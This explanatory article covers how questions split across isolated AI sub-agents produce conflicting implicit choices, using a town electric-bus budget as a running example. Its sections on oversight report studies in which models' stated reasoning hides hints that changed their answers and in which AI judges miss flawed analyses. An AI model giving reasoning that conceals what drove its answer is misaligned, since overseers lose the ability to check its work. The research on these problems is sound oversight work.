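# Global constraints and implicit choices shared across independently answered branches

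## What does it mean to answer a question in separate branches?

A question tree is a large question split into subquestions, which may be split again, with the answers at each level combined to answer the question above. Builders, auditors and government departments have long divided their work in a similar way. In AI, companies use the method to put several copies of a model to work on one large task. Safety researchers have studied it since about 2018 as a way for people to check work that is too long or too difficult to check as a whole.

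Suppose a town council asks whether it should replace its 12 diesel buses with electric ones for at most $12 million. This question is the root, or top, of a tree. The adviser at the root, who may be a person or an AI model, knows the whole task and assembles the final answer. The adviser splits the question into five: which electric buses to buy and at what price, what charging equipment they need, what building works the depot needs, whether electric buses can run the present routes, and how far emissions would fall. Each subquestion, together with everything done to answer it, is a branch. A branch may split again. The depot branch, for example, might split into separate questions about the power connection and the roof. Once a subquestion is small enough, the person or model assigned to it answers it directly. That answer becomes part of the branch's answer, which in turn becomes part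 of the recommendation to the council.

In a strict question tree, the branches are isolated, so whoever answers one sees its subquestion but not the work on the others. For example, whoever prices the chargers does not read the draft on buses. Dividing a report into chapters does not by itself meet this condition.

### Factored cognition

The research nonprofit Ought gave the strict kind its best-known name, factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes mechanisms that break sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks", done by contributors who do not know the big picture. It starts from a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes but works so fast that you get the answer at once. You could answer more questions this way than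 you could alone. Every copy then gets 100 assistants of its own, and so on down. Ought wanted to know which problems such a tree could solve and which it could not, however large it grew.

Separate branches interest people who oversee AI because they may make a model's answer easier to check. If a model gives the council a 200-page recommendation, no councillor can tell whether the whole is right, but a councillor can check the charging branch's figure for the cost of a charger. If every piece, and every step that combines pieces, is small enough for someone to check, then perhaps people can vouch for an answer that none of them could have judged whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer (2022) contrasts supervising the steps of a model's reasoning with supervising only its final results, and treats factoring as a precondition for supervising the steps. The idea has stayed central to the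 field. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) calls task decomposition a core strategy for overseeing capable systems, and cites as an early success a 2021 project on summarizing whole books recursively with the help of human feedback.

Dividing a question into small pieces does not guarantee that people will check it well, though. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. In one condition, a model divided each item into subtasks, filled in its own answer wherever it was confident, and left the rest to the person. Panels of three people were right 62.5% of the time unaided and 64.5% with the subtasks, but on the items that the model got wrong when working alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one of the eight datasets,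 the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. The study compared conditions without establishing cause. Still, the result counts against the hope that decomposition alone will make judges more accurate, because people lost accuracy on the items where their corrections were needed.

### Orchestrators and sub-agents

Commercial AI systems have come to use the same structure, largely for other reasons. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web search. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends that most uses start with a pattern in which a lead agent plans and divides the work, assigns the branches to sub-agents and combines their results. A model or person in this role is called the orchestrator. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, works this way.

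Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a sub-agent as an isolated copy of the model with its own context window, the text a model can process at one time. The sub-agent starts without the history of the main conversation and sends back only its result. Sub-agents cannot exchange messages directly. If one finds something relevant to another, the orchestrator has to identify it and pass it on, and details often get lost after several handoffs.

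Anthropic's reasons for this design are mostly practical. Side work stays out of the main conversation, several parts can run at once, and a reviewer who has not seen the earlier discussion does not share its blind spots. Starting with an empty conversation can also help by itself. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent that kept resuming one long conversation with a series of new sessions that were given a half-built program and no memory of the previous session. The new sessions made faster early progress in every comparison. Delegation as a whole helped less. On randomly drawn programming tasks, sub-agents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent.

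In practice isolation comes in degrees, and a designer sets how much a branch knows about the rest of the task. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, most sub-agents in Claude Code load a file of standing project instructions when they start, but the two built-in kinds for exploring code and planning do not. In OpenAI's rival tool Codex, which Lyu and colleagues studied, each sub-agent keeps its own conversation but works on the same files as the others, so it can come across their work but not their reasoning. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents translate mathematics into a language that a computer can check. There a sub-agent can't see the orchestrator's conversation, but the orchestrator can give it background notes, such as a style guide or a list of statements known to be false.

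### What isolation buys

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) contains the clearest early measurement of how isolation affects an answer. The work was motivated by a concern that when a model explains its reasoning step by step, the explanation may not be what produced the answer. Reasoning is faithful, in the paper's sense, when it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. If the reasoning is unfaithful, a judge can approve every line of it and learn nothing about the answer.

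One study compared three ways of getting a model to reason before answering a multiple-choice question. An example question is whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch.

With chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning in one continuous passage and then chooses an answer. With chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions (what kind of dog is Scooby-Doo, how big is a Great Dane, how big is a pouch) and answers them in turn, all in one context that includes the original question and its earlier answers. Factored decomposition uses the same kind of subquestions but puts each to the model in a new context, so the model estimates the size of a pouch without being told that the original question involves a dog. If a subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the model that has the original question includes that answer in the subquestion's wording. At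 the end, the model receives the original question again with the list of subquestions and answers, and chooses an answer.

The researchers ran all three on 1,200 questions from four standard test sets, using a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. To test faithfulness, they cut the reasoning short to see how much of it the model needed before settling on its answer, and they inserted a mistake to see whether the answer changed. A model that ignores its own reasoning will give the same answer despite either change. They also added influences that the model never mentioned in its reasoning: a remark by the user favouring a wrong answer, or a set of worked examples in which the right choice was always A. A fall in accuracy then means that something outside the stated reasoning influenced the answer.

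| Averages over the four test sets | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Each subquestion in a new context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning (score; higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
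| Change in accuracy when every example's answer is A (points) | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

The two right-hand columns are the more useful comparison because both methods use subquestions and differ mainly in isolation. Most of the improvement on inserted mistakes came from writing subquestions at all, and isolation added about five points. Isolation mattered more when the prompt suggested a wrong answer. Subquestions in one context left the model more easily swayed than plain chain of thought did, and moving them to new contexts cut the damage from 29.1 points to 9.2. Isolation helps here because a copy of the model that has only been asked how big a Great Dane is has no information about which answer the user favours. Some damage remained, plausibly because the model still uses the original question when it splits it into subquestions and when it chooses the final answer.

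Factored decomposition, which answers each subquestion in isolation, was 3.8 percentage points less accurate than decomposition in one context. It was still more accurate than the same model given worked examples and no room to reason, which scored 79.7%.

It is uncertain how far this applies to current models. The 2023 experiment used a single model, now several generations old, on short questions with a fixed list of answers, and nobody can observe a model's true reasoning to confirm the measurements. The underlying problem has not gone away. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in questions put to 12 newer models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. For hints that exploited the models' tendency to agree with the user, the average was only 53.9%. Young did not test whether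 decomposition still reduces the problem.

Isolation can make reasoning more faithful, but a checker must still be able to judge it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three AI models judge analyses of security flaws in code. The jury was given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and even a reference answer. Of the 34 analyses that human reviewers had found incorrect, the jury labelled only 4 incorrect.

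### Twelve buses or fourteen

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found, when they read through the factored answers, that the model sometimes worded a subquestion so that nobody could answer it without more context, then asked it again instead of repairing it. That failure is visible because the answer is missing. The town's five subquestions have a similar problem that is harder to notice, because every one of them can be answered.

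The council has not said how many years the new buses should serve, what electricity price to assume, or how many buses to buy, including spares to cover repairs. Each of these is an open choice point, meaning that the task leaves it undecided and several options are acceptable as long as all branches take the same or compatible ones. For example, it would be reasonable to plan for either 12 or 14 buses.

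Suppose the buses branch reads "replace its 12 diesel buses" as an order for 12 and reports a cost of 8.4 million dollars, at 700,000 each. The charging branch allows for spares, so it equips 14 buses at 100,000 dollars each and reports 1.4 million. The depot branch reports 1.9 million for construction work that would suit either fleet. The figures 12 and 14 appear as facts in the working, but they are implicit choices, which are decisions that a branch makes at an open choice point without saying so. The branches also make implicit choices at the other open points. The buses branch spreads its costs over 12 years of service, while the emissions branch adds up savings over 15. The buses branch estimates fuel savings at a daytime electricity price of 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the charging branch plans to charge overnight at 10.

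The 12 million dollar limit is different because it is a whole-task requirement, a condition on the combined answer that nobody can judge from any one branch alone. Other examples would be a single style or a single set of assumptions. The adviser at the root adds up the three costs, gets 11.7 million dollars and tells the council that the plan fits. But that total covers 12 buses and chargers for 14. A consistent plan would cost 11.5 million dollars for 12 buses, which is within the limit, or 13.1 million for 14, which is over it. The correct answer therefore depends on the number of buses, which nobody asked the council about.

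A careful checker who took the branches one at a time would pass all of them, because the price per bus is right, the chargers are correctly costed and the arithmetic holds. Isolating the branches makes this check manageable, since everything behind the charging figure is in the charging branch. But it also meant that the charging figure had to be worked out without access to the buses branch, where the order was for only 12 buses.

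## Which requirements belong to the whole answer and to no single branch?

The spending limit in the bus report and the need for one fleet size are both whole-task requirements. The adviser can divide the spending limit into allowances for the branches, but the branch that buys buses and the branch that equips them must both use the same fleet size of 12. Whole-task requirements fall into four broad kinds: totals, agreement, coverage without repetition, and properties of the finished text such as coherence and style.

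### The four kinds in the town's report

A total is a sum that every branch adds to. Money is the obvious example, and length is another. If the council will read at most 40 pages and each of the five branches writes 10, the report is 10 pages too long even though every chapter is a reasonable length. Risk also builds up across branches. If each branch has a 10% chance of containing a serious mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that none of the five contains one is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

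The time needed for each branch adds up only when one job must wait for another, as when the depot needs a new power connection before anyone can install chargers. If the two jobs can run side by side, the adviser can give both branches the same deadline. A checker can then test the project's deadline one branch at a time, because the project will be ready on time whenever both branches are.

Agreement means that all branches use the same value at an open choice point, such as the number of buses, the electricity price or the years of service. A plan for 14 buses is fine on its own but conflicts with a plan for 12. At some choice points, the values only have to be compatible. Thirteen charging places would serve 12 buses, so the council may accept any plan with at least as many places as buses.

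Coverage without repetition means that every item appears in exactly one branch. The depot's power connection could go under charging costs or depot costs. If both branches include it, the report counts the town's cost twice. If neither does, the total is too low, though each branch's writer could reasonably say it belonged in the other. Driver training is a worse case because none of the five subquestions mentions it.

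The remaining kind of requirement applies to the writing and reasoning of the report as a whole. The council wants the chapters to support one recommendation, use each term in the same sense and give the most space to what matters most.

Whether a requirement belongs to the whole answer can depend on how the task is divided. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that splits a trip into transport, accommodation, dining and attractions, and plans the four in parallel. The system sorts the traveller's requirements into local ones, which each concern a single branch, and global ones, with the budget as the main example. A rule against eating at the same restaurant twice is local because it concerns only the dining branch. If the trip were split by day instead, the same rule would apply across all the branches.

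On TravelPlanner, a standard set of test trips, the system always obeyed the restaurant rule, which is local to dining. It kept to the budget on all the easy trips, 93% of the medium ones and 88% of the hard ones. This only loosely supports the idea that global requirements are harder, because the system met requests for a particular cuisine, which are also local to dining, just 82% to 85% of the time. A more direct test removed the mechanism that checks the four plans against the global requirements and sends them back for changes. The share of trips that met every requirement fell from 91.67% to 75.56%. Removing one of the two components that rank candidate plans lowered it almost as much, to 77.78%, so the results did not depend on coordination alone. Three-quarters of the trips still met every requirement without the checking mechanism, which suggests that isolated branches can often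 satisfy a total by luck when the limit leaves some room.

### When do checks on the parts guarantee the whole?

Suppose that *n* branches return the answers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and each passes a local check that depends on that answer alone. Together, the answers must also satisfy a condition G(x₁, …, xₙ). In the town's case, x₁, x₂ and x₃ could be the costs of buses, chargers and depot works in millions of dollars, and G could be the condition that x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 12.

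Local checks guarantee G only if the adviser confines each branch to a set of permitted answers, and every combination of permitted answers satisfies G. If Aᵢ is the set for branch *i*, the condition is

A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ ⊆ {(x₁, …, xₙ) : G(x₁, …, xₙ) holds}

where the left side stands for all the ways of picking one answer from each set. It is easy to see why this is enough: whatever the branches pick, G holds. It is also necessary. Suppose a single combination of permitted answers breaks G. Each branch could return its part of that combination and pass its own check, and because the branches are isolated, none of them could know to avoid it. They might still satisfy G in practice, for example because copies of one model tend to make the same choice, but nobody would have guaranteed it.

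*Decoupling the Multiagent Disjunctive Temporal Problem* (Boerkoel and Durfee, 2013) defines this condition for scheduling. Several agents each plan their own day, but their tasks depend on one another. For example, one person's report has to be ready before another's meeting. The problem is decoupled when each agent has at least one workable schedule and any combination of the agents' workable schedules also works jointly. Without the first requirement, a problem would count as decoupled even if the agents were allowed no schedules at all, because there would be no combination that could fail.

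### The price of independence

Suppose the limit is 12 million dollars and three branches each spend 5 million. Each branch is within the limit, and so is each pair, at 10 million, but all three together spend 15 million. A checker could therefore compare every pair of branches and still miss the problem.

Capping each of the three branches at 4 million keeps the total within the 12 million limit, so each can be answered without knowing what the others spend. But the caps also rule out a plan that spends 6, 3 and 3 million, which the town could afford. The adviser therefore loses some good plans that divide the money unevenly.

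A rough estimate of the loss assumes that costs can take any value from zero upward and counts every combination totaling at most 12 equally. For three branches, these combinations fill a pyramid with a volume of 12³/6 = 288, and the caps of 4 mark out a cube inside it with a volume of 4³ = 64, so the caps keep 22% of the combinations. No other caps that add up to 12 keep more, because three numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. For *n* branches, the largest share that caps can keep is n!/nⁿ, which is 50% for two branches and under 4% for five.

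These figures overstate the usual loss because they give plans with nearly free buses the same weight as realistic ones. An adviser who knows roughly what things cost can set the caps to fit the good plans. Equal caps would make no sense for the town, where 12 buses alone cost 8.4 million dollars. Caps of 8.5 million for buses, 1.5 million for chargers and 2 million for the depot would allow the consistent 12-bus plan at 11.5 million. But they would exclude an 11.6 million plan with cheaper buses at 8 million, chargers at 1.2 million, and depot works raised to 2.4 million by a better power connection. Some methods of dividing a budget are better than others, but any fixed division that uses up the whole limit excludes some affordable plans.

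Boerkoel and Durfee measured the same tradeoff in scheduling. In their worked example, a task can take place at any time between 7:00 and 12:00, but after decoupling it has to start between 10:30 and 11:20. The agent gives up most of the original window but can move the task within those 50 minutes without asking anyone. Their method solved loosely connected problems with 64 agents in under a second and kept at least a tenth of the consistent sets of local schedules. An earlier method that worked out every joint solution took more than 100 seconds with four agents. They judged that the gain in speed outweighed the lost schedules, but granted that agents with fewer options cope less well with disruption.

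Requiring branches to agree leaves them less room than constraining their total does. If the buses branch and the charging branch may each choose 12 or 14, two of the four possible combinations are mismatches. The only way to guarantee agreement between isolated branches is to allow them all the same single number, which means making the choice for them. A branch then can't act on what it learns. For example, the depot branch may find that the building holds only 12 buses after the adviser has told everyone to plan for 14. Where compatible values are enough, the adviser can be less strict, say by allowing at most 13 buses and requiring at least 13 charging places. Every combination then works, though the town may pay for a charger it does not need.

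Coverage is easier to secure. The adviser assigns each item to one branch, so that only the depot branch prices the power connection, for example. Each branch can then avoid repeating the others by staying within its own list. Completeness is harder to ensure. If every branch covers its list, the report covers everything the adviser listed, but it will still omit driver training if the adviser never wrote it down.

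### Solvable parts can make an unsolvable whole

In all these examples a good combination exists, and the difficulty is in steering isolated branches towards it. Sometimes no combination works, even though each part looks easy. Suppose three bus lines each need a midday charge, and the depot's one fast charger is free only at noon and at one o'clock. A separate branch plans each line. Either time suits every line, and any two lines can take different times, but there are too few times for all three.

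No permitted sets will help, because no satisfactory combination exists. In the 5+5+5 example, three branches spend 5 million each and every pair passes a comparison. Here, at least one pair always fails, because three bus lines with two charging times must include two lines with the same time. Moving one of those two only creates a clash with the third, so an adviser could go on repairing pairs indefinitely without learning that the task is impossible.

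The trouble arises because the requirements form a closed loop. If the first line had to differ from the second, and the second from the third, but the first and third could charge together, they could charge at noon, one and noon. More generally, when requirements between pairs of branches form no loop, and every option in one branch has a compatible option in the next, someone can start at any branch and work outward without getting stuck. Strictly isolated branches cannot do this, because each choice depends on the one made in the previous branch.

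The logician Ernst Specker told a parable with this structure in *The logic of non-simultaneously decidable propositions* (1960). A wise man who does not want his daughter to marry shows each suitor three closed boxes and asks which contain a gem and which are empty. With three boxes and two labels, every prediction gives at least two boxes the same label. The father has the suitor open two such boxes, and each time one contains a gem and the other is empty.

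The suitors' experience seems to show that any two boxes differ. If the first is full, the second is empty, so the third is full. But the first and third must also differ, which would make the third empty. No arrangement of gems satisfies all three conditions, but nobody can catch the contradiction because only two of the boxes will ever open. Specker was interested in quantum mechanics, where physicists cannot test certain statements about a system together. An adviser who asks only whether each pair of subquestions has a joint answer can miss a similar contradiction, which appears only when all three are considered together.

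### When can separate changes be merged?

Database designers face a version of the adviser's problem. A large database keeps copies of its records on many servers. Requiring the servers to coordinate before every change would make the system slow, and it would stop whenever a connection failed. But without any coordination, two changes that were each correct could combine into an error.

*Serializable Isolation for Snapshot Databases* (Cahill, Röhm and Fekete, 2008) gives the well-known example of a hospital that requires at least one doctor on duty in every shift. A doctor who wants to leave runs a small program that marks the doctor as off duty, counts who is still on duty, and cancels the change if the count is zero. If the only two doctors on duty run the program at the same moment, each copy works from a snapshot of the records taken when it started, so each counts the other doctor as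 still on duty. Both changes go through, and the shift has no doctor.

The program never breaks the rule when it runs alone. The database would have prevented the two copies from writing to the same record, but they write to different ones. Cahill and colleagues also give a banking example. Two accounts hold 50 dollars each, and their sum must stay positive. One withdrawal takes the first account to −20 while another takes the second to −30. Either withdrawal alone would have kept the sum positive, but together they leave −50. Database researchers call this kind of error write skew.

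Suppose the town's draft plan keeps two old diesel buses in reserve and the council insists on at least one. The emissions branch recommends scrapping one of them after checking that the other remains. The depot branch needs a parking space and recommends scrapping the other after making the same check. Each recommendation is sound given the shared draft, but together they leave no buses in reserve.

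*Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) gives a general rule for such cases. It defines an invariant as a condition that must always hold, and a valid database state as one that satisfies the invariant. Suppose two copies start from the same valid state and change separately, with each copy remaining valid after every step. The changes are invariant confluent if merging the two copies gives another valid state, whatever permitted changes each copy has made.

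Bailis and colleagues proved that this property is both necessary and sufficient for working without coordination. If it holds, each server can check changes against its own copy, accept the valid ones and merge later. Otherwise, some pair of histories is valid separately but invalid together. If the connection between two servers is down while those histories develop, neither server can detect the conflict, so each must accept a change that will make the merged result invalid, refuse changes that look valid, or wait for the other.

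The result depends on both the requirement and the kind of change. The same limit can be safe for one kind of change and unsafe for another, as some of their cases show when compared with counterparts from the bus report.

| Requirement | Change made separately | Always safe to merge? | In the bus report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A total stays under a limit | Increase it | No | Each branch adds a cost |
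| A total stays under a limit | Decrease it | Yes | Each branch finds savings in a plan that already fits |
| Every label is unique | Choose a particular label | No | Two branches both name a table "Table 5" |
| Every label is unique | Take any label from one's own range | Yes | The depot branch uses D1 and D2, the charging branch C1 and C2 |
| Every reference has a target | Add a reference to an existing item | Yes | A branch cites a table in the shared draft |
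| Every reference has a target | Delete an item | No | A branch cuts a table that another has just cited |

Many real requirements can be met without coordination. Bailis and colleagues examined the 12 invariants in TPC-C, a standard database test modelled on a wholesale supplier, and found that 10 needed no coordination. The other two required order numbers to run in sequence. For these, they could limit coordination to one small step by giving each order a temporary label and assigning its real number at the last moment. Their prototype handled 25 times as many new orders per second as the best earlier result. Similarly, branches of a report can label their tables however they like and leave the numbering to the adviser.

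According to the paper, the method protects only the invariants that someone has written down. The town council had specified a spending limit but not a fleet size, so the plan with mismatched buses and chargers met the stated requirement.

In *Complete CALM*, Hellerstein (2026) treats invariant confluence as one case of a broader criterion for any system that receives information gradually and issues results it cannot take back. Such a system needs no coordination exactly when results issued on partial information can always grow into a common, permitted result as more information arrives. Hellerstein's example is an election in which three people vote for one of two candidates. After one vote for each, it is safe to announce that there is no majority yet, because naming a winner later only adds to the announcement. If every announcement has to be final, the same statement rules out a winner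 and amounts to closing the polls early. Hellerstein calls an irrevocable decision that removes possibilities in this way a commitment.

If the branch answering the charging subquestion returns "100,000 dollars per bus", someone who can see the whole task can still choose the fleet size. An answer of "1.4 million dollars" already commits the town to equipping 14 buses. Some requirements force a commitment, and the designer then has to decide who makes it. For unique identifiers, Hellerstein gives the options of reserving them beforehand, rejecting one of two clashing records, or settling for a weaker requirement.

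### Why coherence and style resist the same treatment

All of this assumes that someone can write G down. A spending limit takes one line, but it is not clear that anyone can write down the requirement that a report be coherent.

In *Coherence*, the philosopher Neta describes coherence as a feature of composite representations, which are made up of other representations. Theories, plans, stories and sets of beliefs are examples, and so is a report. Each statement in a theory may be reasonable to accept, and each step in a plan reasonable to adopt, while the whole is unacceptable because the parts do not fit together.

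Neta makes this more exact by separating two kinds of rational constraint. A narrow-scope constraint forbids a single belief, such as the belief that the buses both will and will not last 12 years. A wide-scope constraint forbids a combination, such as believing that they will last 12 years while also believing that they won't. Some combinations are forbidden only because they include a belief that is already forbidden, such as believing a contradiction and also believing that tomorrow is Tuesday. Setting these trivial cases aside, Neta defines coherence as compliance with all the wide-scope constraints of rationality.

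Excluding trivial cases is useful for question trees too. A multiplication error in the charging branch makes the whole report wrong, but a checker who reads only that branch can find it. The costs branch assumes the buses last 12 years and the emissions branch assumes 15, and a checker can defend either figure, so reading one branch alone would not reveal the conflict. Neta says that in an incoherent whole, a reason to accept one part is also a reason to reject another. Here, good evidence that the buses last 15 years would support the emissions branch and count against the costs branch.

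The level of confidence in each branch's claims also matters. Neta uses the example of a lottery with exactly one winning ticket. If there are 100 tickets, a person can coherently be 99% confident of each ticket that it will lose, but cannot coherently believe outright that every ticket will lose and that one will win. A similar problem arises when several branches each report that their costs will probably not overrun and the adviser drops "probably" from all of them. The assembled report then states that nothing will overrun, although no branch had grounds for that certainty.

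Several philosophers have tried to measure coherence numerically, which would at least let an adviser set a threshold. Neta argues that this is a mistake, because one plan can be more coherent than another without every plan having a place on a scale. Moretti and Akiba also proved in 2007 that, for all the formal measures then available, the score depends on how the same content is divided into statements. Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all the statements are true by the product of their separate probabilities. Five independent statements with a probability of one half each get a score of 1. If all five are combined into one statement and the second is listed again beside it, the score is 2, although the content has not changed. This is a serious defect for a question tree, because the adviser chooses how to divide the content and could raise the report's score just by dividing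 it into different chapters.

Neta's own account is no easy substitute, since it defines coherence in terms of what rationality requires and gives no independent test of what rationality requires. The condition on permitted answers arguably still applies in principle. If any coherent report exists, the adviser can guarantee coherence by permitting each branch only its chapter of that report, but then the adviser has already written the report. Nobody knows how to describe a larger set of permitted answers for each branch that would let it discover something while ensuring that every combination of chapters is coherent.

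Particular conflicts are easier to deal with. Once someone notices that the lifetime of a bus matters in two chapters, the chapters only need to agree on a figure, and the adviser can set it at 12 years. Much of style is also a matter of agreement, such as whether to write "per cent" or "%", whether costs include tax, and whether the report calls the vehicles "electric buses" or "e-buses". The adviser can easily decide all of these beforehand.

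The remaining requirements concern how the chapters fit together. A 30-page chapter on the depot may be excellent and still be too long for a report that gives the buses 5 pages. If each branch sensibly begins by explaining how an electric bus works, the council reads the explanation five times. The routes chapter may rely on a term that the charging chapter defines 20 pages later. An adviser can prevent some of these faults with instructions, but to find the rest, someone has to read the assembled report from start to finish. That takes more work than checking any one branch and offsets part of the work that dividing the report was meant to save.

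## Why do competent branches make incompatible choices?

The buses branch planned for 12 buses because the council asked about replacing 12, and the charging branch planned for 14 to allow for breakdowns. Neither figure is an error, and more careful work in either branch might well have left its figure unchanged. The plan failed only because the report used both figures.

Programmers meet the same problem when they divide up a program. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) describes two AI agents that each write part of one component. One stores its records in a list, while the other expects a dictionary, which stores each record under a key. Each part is correct alone, but they fail when combined. In the experiment, Chacón Sartori told one agent to prefer lists and the other to prefer dictionaries, so the results show what happens when agents' preferences differ, but not how often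 they would differ without being told to.

Even a more capable model in the charging branch could not have been sure of avoiding the mismatch. Heng (2026) proves in *Global Coherence* that someone with a partial view can be certain of acting correctly exactly when, for anything they might see, at least one action is acceptable in every situation consistent with it. The charging branch sees the same instructions whether the buses branch orders 12 buses or 14. If the number of charging places has to equal the number of buses, no number is right in both situations. If the council accepts spare places, 14 is right in both, so the branch can guarantee a valid answer without learning what the other branch chose. When *k* situations look alike and no action is right in more than one of them, the best chance of being right that anyone can guarantee is 1 in *k*, by picking at random.

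Heng tested this on 40 tasks in which three teams made, undid and remade changes to one shared setting, and a model had to act on the current version. The model solved all 40 when it could see the last event. With that event hidden, three histories looked identical, and the model solved between 12 and 17 tasks, about as many as guessing would. Longer reasoning, majority votes and separate reviewers did not help significantly. When Heng added one sentence stating the hidden event, the model solved all 40 again.

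Capability can still help a branch notice that the fleet size is undecided and report a price per bus instead of a total. But the phrase "replace its 12 diesel buses" does not seem ambiguous.

### Cognition's case against parallel agents

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the AI programmer Devin, made the best-known version of this argument in a June 2025 post, "Don't Build Multi-Agents". *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025) quotes the post's two principles. The first is to share context between agents, including the full record of what each has done. The second is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

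Yan's example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between green pipes. An orchestrator asks one sub-agent for the background and another for the bird. As *Cognition / Devin* summarizes the post, the first sub-agent produces scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., and the second produces a bird that doesn't look like part of a game. The orchestrator then has to combine the two.

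Yan gave two reasons why sending every sub-agent the original request along with its own part is not enough to prevent incompatible choices. One is that the request is only a fraction of the information the orchestrator has. By the time it divides the work, it may have read files, asked the user questions and settled several points itself, all of which affect how a sub-agent should understand its part.

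Suppose the orchestrator passes on all of that too. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) reports an interview in which Yan said that agents working in parallel would still clash, because each keeps making decisions that the others cannot see. The instruction "build a Flappy Bird clone" does not specify a drawing style or scale, so two agents given it can draw at different sizes. The town has the same problem. Seeing the council's full question might have nudged the charging branch towards 12 buses, but the question does not mention spares or give an electricity price.

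In 2025, Yan recommended using one agent that works through the task in order, so that it has a record of every earlier decision when it makes the next one. Sub-agents could look things up for it but should not make decisions that affect the shared work.

Yan argued from experience building a product, with the Flappy Bird failure as an illustration, and gave no measurements. The argument also applies more to some tasks than to others. Floyd, in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, contrasts the game with a request to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. That job splits into many searches, none of which needs another's results. Floyd is right that the searches depend on each other much less than the parts of a game do, though they still share a choice or two. If one search counts the directors in office today and another counts those in the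 last annual report, the combined list will not describe the boards at any single date.

In April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that it had changed its position and now used several agents together in a few specific ways. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), the company's rule is that these systems work best when only one agent writes and the others advise or criticize. One agent reviews Devin's code without having seen the work that led to it, and finds an average of two bugs in each set of proposed changes, about 58% of them severe. Devin then uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to decide which bugs to fix. The new rule keeps the substance of the 2025 argument, because the extra agents can disagree with the writer without adding their own decisions to the code.

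### How likely are branches to agree?

Even when nobody coordinates them, branches will often make the same choice, because one option seems more natural than the rest. A short calculation gives the odds. Suppose an open choice point has *k* options, and each branch picks option *i* with probability pᵢ. If *n* branches choose independently, the chance that they all pick option *i* is pᵢ multiplied by itself *n* times, or pᵢⁿ. They cannot all agree on two options at once, so the chances add up:

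P(all agree) = p₁ⁿ + p₂ⁿ + … + pₖⁿ

Suppose each branch has a 90% chance of planning for 12 buses and a 10% chance of planning for 14. Two branches agree 82% of the time, but five all agree with probability 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or about 59%. If the report has four such choices, each independent of the others, the chance that all five branches agree on all four is 0.59⁴, or about 12%.

The table shows how the chance that five branches agree everywhere changes with the strength of the default, when there is one alternative.

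| How often a branch picks the default | One choice point | Four choice points | Ten choice points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

A default that looks strong in one branch therefore does little to keep a long report consistent. Each branch chooses 12 buses nine times out of ten, but the assembled report is consistent only one time in eight.

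The calculation overestimates how often reports contain conflicts for some tasks. Not every branch uses every figure. Only three of the town's branches need the fleet size, and three branches agree at one point 73% of the time and at four points together 28% of the time. Where values only have to be compatible, more combinations are acceptable. Disagreements may also cluster, for example when one unusual branch departs from the default everywhere, which leaves more reports with no disagreements. But the formula also assumes that every branch has the same default. This is often untrue, and different defaults can make conflicts much more common.

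### Focal points and shared defaults

People match one another's choices more often than they would by chance. The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to this in 1960 with a set of puzzles. In one, two people win a prize if both name heads or both name tails. Neither side of the coin is better, but most people say heads. An option that stands out in this way is called a focal point. For the town, 12 is a focal point because it is the only fleet size in the council's question, but the electricity price has no obvious focal point.

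One might expect copies of a single AI model to do better than people, since they share the same training and so the same sense of what stands out. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models and 301 people on 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. One group only had to give a valid answer, another had to match an unseen partner, and a third had to differ from one. The paper then calculated how often two independent answers matched.

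| Who answered | Any valid answer (% the same) | Trying to match (% the same) | Trying to differ (% the same) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| Two different models | 37 | 53 | 9 |
| Two people | 14 | 31 | 4 |

Copies of one model agreed far more than people did, and different models fell in between. Using one model throughout therefore gives an orchestrator some consistency without extra effort. The first column of figures applies to implicit choices, because a branch cannot try to match others on a choice it has not identified. Trying to match made a large difference on some questions. When models were asked for any positive number, 1 made up only 5.8% of their answers, but 78.8% when they had to match a partner.

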